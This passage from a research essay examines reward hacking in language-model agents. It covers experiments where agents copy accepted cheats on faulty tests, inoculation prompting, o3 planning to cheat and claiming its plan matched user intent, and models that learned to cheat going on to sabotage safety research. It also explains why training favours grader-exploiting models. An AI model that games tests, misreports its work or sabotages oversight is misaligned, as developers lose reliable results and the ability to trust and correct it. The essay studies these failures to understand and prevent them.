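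Vaid considers two explanations for the copying. Agents may take the mark as permission, or the cheat may show them a method that works. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate, copying fell from 96% to 68%. This suggests that permission matters, but most agents still copied the cheat, so seeing a method that works probably matters too. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one still cheated.

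Knowing about the flaw did not reliably stop agents from cheating either. When Vaid put a note above the cheat to warn agents about the bad test, the share of GPT-4.1 agents that copied it fell from 86% to 44%. With gpt-5.6-luna, it fell only from 95% to 81%. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied its teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

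### What permission changes in training

Telling a model that cheating is allowed can also change what it learns from cheating. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues showed that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. When the training prompt presented cheating as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, the models still learned to cheat but did not develop this wider misbehaviour.

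Jose and Stastny reproduced the result with a Llama model. The rewarded cheats were the same with and without permission, so the difference came from what the model had read about them in the prompt. One interpretation is that without permission, cheating is practice at doing what the model knows its developer doesn't want, and permission turns it into practice at following instructions.

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found a related effect when researchers trained a model only on examples of cheating solutions, under prompts that asked for cheating. With two of the four prompts, the model then wrote correct programs more often than before training. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models cheated almost every time with the training prompt and hardly ever without it.

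The effect is not always this clear. Jose and Stastny mention another group that found no measurable benefit in the models it tested. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) cites evidence that the technique only partially protects against reward hacking in reinforcement learning, and points out that a user can bring the behaviour back by typing a similar prompt.

### Why a model might follow the grader

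A model might cheat because it takes the grader as the best evidence of what the developer wants. This is plausible when a prompt asks for a program that passes all the tests, and it could explain why o3 sometimes insisted that its plan was what the user intended. In these cases, it would help if the model were better at inferring what the developer wants. But this explanation doesn't fit the late o3 checkpoint, which had learned that the leadership wanted honesty and still followed the grader.

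METR suggests that a model may see the task as a game in which unusual solutions are part of the challenge. That view would suit a cybersecurity exercise, where the point is to break into systems. It would also explain how a model can condemn cheating in general and then cheat on a benchmark. The Alzheimer's prompt was meant to rule this out, and o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. METR admits the story was contrived, so o3 may not have believed anything real was at stake. The promise-breaking test is harder to explain this way, because a model that was only playing would have no obvious reason to change its behaviour so much when the grader's preference changed.

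The remaining possibility is that the model knows what the developer wants but has learned to pursue the grader's approval instead. The belief experiments are the most direct evidence for this, at least for models without safety training. The increase in cheating after reinforcement learning is also consistent with it, though greater skill could explain that increase too. These explanations can all apply to the same model on different tasks, and a small incentive from the grader may be enough to make a model cheat when it is unsure what the developer wants.

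### The motive to serve the inferred intent

Inverse reward design addresses only the first of these explanations. Rob infers what Alice wants and then plans to get as much of it as possible. He has no reason to exploit a flaw in her written reward, because he isn't trying to collect that reward. His builders set his motive when they wrote the planning step, but a language model acquires its motives in training, which rewards high scores from the grader.

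Suppose 5 out of 100 training tasks have a faulty test that every honest solution fails. A skilled model that always serves the developer will pass 95 tasks, while an equally skilled model that uses its understanding of people to predict what the grader will accept will pass all 100. Training can't distinguish between them on the 95 sound tasks, where they behave identically, but it favours the one that cheats on the other five. Making both models better at inferring the developer's wishes would not change this. Using the uncertain reward models described earlier would not change it either if the model being trained learned to predict and exploit their scores.

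The developer could plant tasks whose tests are known to be faulty and give full marks for reporting the faults. This should make honest reports more common, but a model that aims only for a high score would also learn to report flaws, at least where it expects a reward for doing so. Even the 84 reports from Claude Opus 5.5 don't show whether it had this motive. To find out, someone would have to change the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards and see whether it still reports the flaw.
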